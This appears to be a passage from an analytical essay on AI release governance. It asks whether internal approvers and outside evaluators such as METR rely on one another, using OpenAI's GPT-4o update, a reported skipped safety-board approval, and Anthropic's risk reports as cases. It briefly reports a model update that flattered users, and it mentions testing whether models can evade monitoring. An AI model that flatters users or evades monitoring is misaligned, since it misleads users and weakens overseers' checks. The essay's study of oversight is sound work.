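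By OpenAI's account, its decision-makers considered holding back the update because of the expert testers' subjective impressions, despite good results elsewhere, but launched it because the users in the trial liked it. They weighed the evidence deliberately and got it wrong. They acted more like the engineer who sees a worrying result and signs anyway than like bystanders who each assume that someone else has called for help, although nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI thought the update was dangerous.

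They probably gave the user trial too much weight. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious behavioural fault. Expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones, and trials go well for 80% of the faulty updates and 90% of the sound ones. A good trial alone lowers the chance of a fault only from 5% to about 4.5%. If an expert is also uneasy, and the two signals are otherwise unrelated, the chance is about 22%. A tester's vague impression can deserve far more weight than a precise measurement if the tester notices most faults and the measurement usually comes out well whether or not there is a fault.

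Reliance could still have played a part earlier. A tester with a vague worry might have let it go because she expected the user trial to settle the matter, and the researchers who studied emotional reliance might have assumed that the launch tests covered flattery. OpenAI's account contains no evidence of either, but the company published it a week after the release, when it had an interest in presenting the mistake as a reasonable judgment. The account also attributes the decision only to "we", so an outsider cannot tell who decided, who objected or what anyone expected the others to catch.

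The changes OpenAI announced are mostly suited to correcting errors in how evidence is weighed. The company promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if they are hard to measure and the user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for flattery, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. The flattery tests would also make the parties less likely to rely on one another, because nobody could then assume that some other test covers flattery. Every launch would need explicit approval of the model's behaviour, but the announcement did not specify who would give it, so this requirement may be weaker than it sounds.

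### When somebody skips an approval

A different failure occurs when a company never asks someone whose approval is required. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. If so, the board's members had no chance to check before the test began, so the failure was not caused by their trusting someone else to check carefully.

The people running the test could have relied on others, for example if they believed that OpenAI had already cleared the model, but the reported facts do not establish that. The procedure needs a separate mark, *not asked*, for cases like this, because marking the board as "told" could mislead readers into thinking that its members had accepted a colleague's word.

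A company can prevent skipped approvals with a technical lock that keeps a model from users until the approval is recorded, much as manufacturers quarantine a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person certifies it. Such a lock would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI's decision-makers had looked at the evidence and wanted to go ahead.

### Reasons to suspect that the parties lean on one another

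The best-supported reason to think the parties rely on one another is that they share evidence. Every figure in METR's October review came from Anthropic's report, so if the underlying tests were faulty, both METR and the company's own approvers would have been wrong. Governments and boards that receive a company's summary depend on its evidence in the same way. This can happen even when every reviewer is diligent, so asking reviewers to be more conscientious will not remove the dependence.

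The August report may contain an example. According to the blog post on the report, Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in the classifiers that screen out dangerous requests. The company then judged chemical and biological risks to be worse than it had in an earlier assessment. Readers of the earlier assessment had presumably assumed that the classifiers worked as described. But it is unclear from the post whether anyone was responsible for checking this, so the gap could reflect misplaced trust, a poor test or a technical mistake.

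Short deadlines, such as the 30 days that Anthropic allows for a formal outside review, also increase a reviewer's reliance on the company. The eight misalignment claims contain 14 separate points, because some claims have several parts. One person with about 21 working days could spend a day and a half on each point, including writing the review. That is enough time to read an argument closely, but probably not enough to design and run a new test of whether a model can evade monitoring, so the reviewer has to take most of the evidence from the company.

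Outside reviewers may also put in less effort when their comments arrive weeks after the approval or when they have no power to stop a release, because they might reasonably doubt that better work will change anything. METR criticised the August report despite the prospect of its review arriving late, which is some evidence against this.

Knowing that a later check is coming may affect the company's own staff more than the outsiders. An approver who knows that METR or a government will examine the model might let a doubtful claim through, assuming that someone else will catch it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. The trustees may have thought the internal review was good enough, or they may have known that METR was going to review the report anyway. If they knew, not requesting a review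 would be sensible as long as METR's was a good substitute, but METR itself called its review lightweight.

The comfort of a later check is most dangerous when people overestimate that check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence to play that role, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's rules for formal reviewers prohibit family and romantic relationships and shared homes, but do not mention friendship.

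The objection about authority is the strongest part of Gyges's case, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic invited METR in. The objection about independence is harder to reconcile with what METR has published about Anthropic since May.

### Reasons to think that they check for themselves

METR's reputation depends on finding problems that companies missed. Anthropic's policy tries to use this incentive by requiring formal reviewers to have reasons to be candid. Cotra adds that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge their work. Such public feedback resembles the individual feedback that kept people working hard in the Berlin experiments. Publishing works less well when the company redacts the most informative evidence, because readers then cannot tell a perceptive evaluator from a credulous one.

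A reviewer's published dissent is stronger evidence of independence than its incentives are. In May, METR found one report inadequately argued. In October it found another inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and in November it questioned whether some models had crossed a threshold. A party that deferred to Anthropic would not have written this. Still, METR may be unusual, and dissent proves only that a reviewer noticed some problems. A reviewer could criticise a report's reasoning and still rely too heavily on its data.

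Reviewers also have different skills. Anthropic may give different sections of a Risk Report to different outside experts, and METR's October and November reviews covered one section each. An evaluator who is the only outsider reading a section cannot rely on another outsider to make up for a poor job, but she and the company's staff could still rely on each other.

Access is improving as well. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff roughly the same internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and office space. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis. With that much access, the METR staff can run tests themselves instead of only reading the company's results. But they will also work among Anthropic's staff and hear the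 company's explanations as they go, so their checks may become more thorough but less independent.

The few named individuals are another reason for optimism. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes put their names to the October review, so anyone who thinks they missed something knows whom to ask. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is answerable for carrying out its policy and cannot easily claim that this was somebody else's job. In OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o decision, no one person has a comparable role.

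The published cases support the worry about shared evidence much more strongly than the worry about reduced effort. In its reviews, METR, an outside party, relied on the company's data but interpreted it independently. In the GPT-4o case, people heard a warning and gave it too little weight. Neither example shows anyone checking less because someone else was going to check, but published documents would rarely reveal that even if it were common.

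### Records and experiments that could settle it

A company could start by recording each party's verdict on each claim before that party sees anyone else's. If an outside evaluator usually drops its doubts after reading the internal reviewers' draft, investigators can ask whether it found new evidence there or simply deferred to the reviewers. METR publishes its original review next to the updated one, which lets outsiders make part of that comparison. For GPT-4o, the most useful records would be the testers' notes from before the launch and anything they wrote about what they expected the user trial to catch.

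The arrival of evaluators inside companies also allows a rough natural experiment. Anthropic could count the objections its own staff raise to each section of a Risk Report before and after METR's new access began. If objections fell from 40 to 25 in the sections METR examines and stayed at about 40 in the others, that would suggest staff had started to rely on METR. But staff could also have found less to object to because people drafted more carefully what they knew METR would read.

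An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would take safety files from past releases and insert known mistakes, such as a test that measures the wrong thing or a conclusion that the data do not support. They would tell half the reviewers, chosen at random, that an outside evaluator would examine the same file afterwards. They would also give half of each group an earlier reviewer's draft that had missed some of the mistakes. If reviewers found fewer mistakes when they expected a later check, that would be evidence of loafing. If reviewers who saw the draft missed the same mistakes it did more often than reviewers who had not seen it, they were probably letting the draft guide them.

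A single large developer could run such an experiment. If twenty reviewers were each given six planted flaws, and half of the reviewers expected a later check, each group would have 60 chances to detect a flaw. That is slightly more than the 54 or so per group needed to detect a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 55%, the break-even point for two signers. The true requirement would be somewhat higher, because a careless reviewer will tend to miss several flaws. Detecting a fall of only 5 or 10 points would take far more reviewers, so several companies might have to pool their results.
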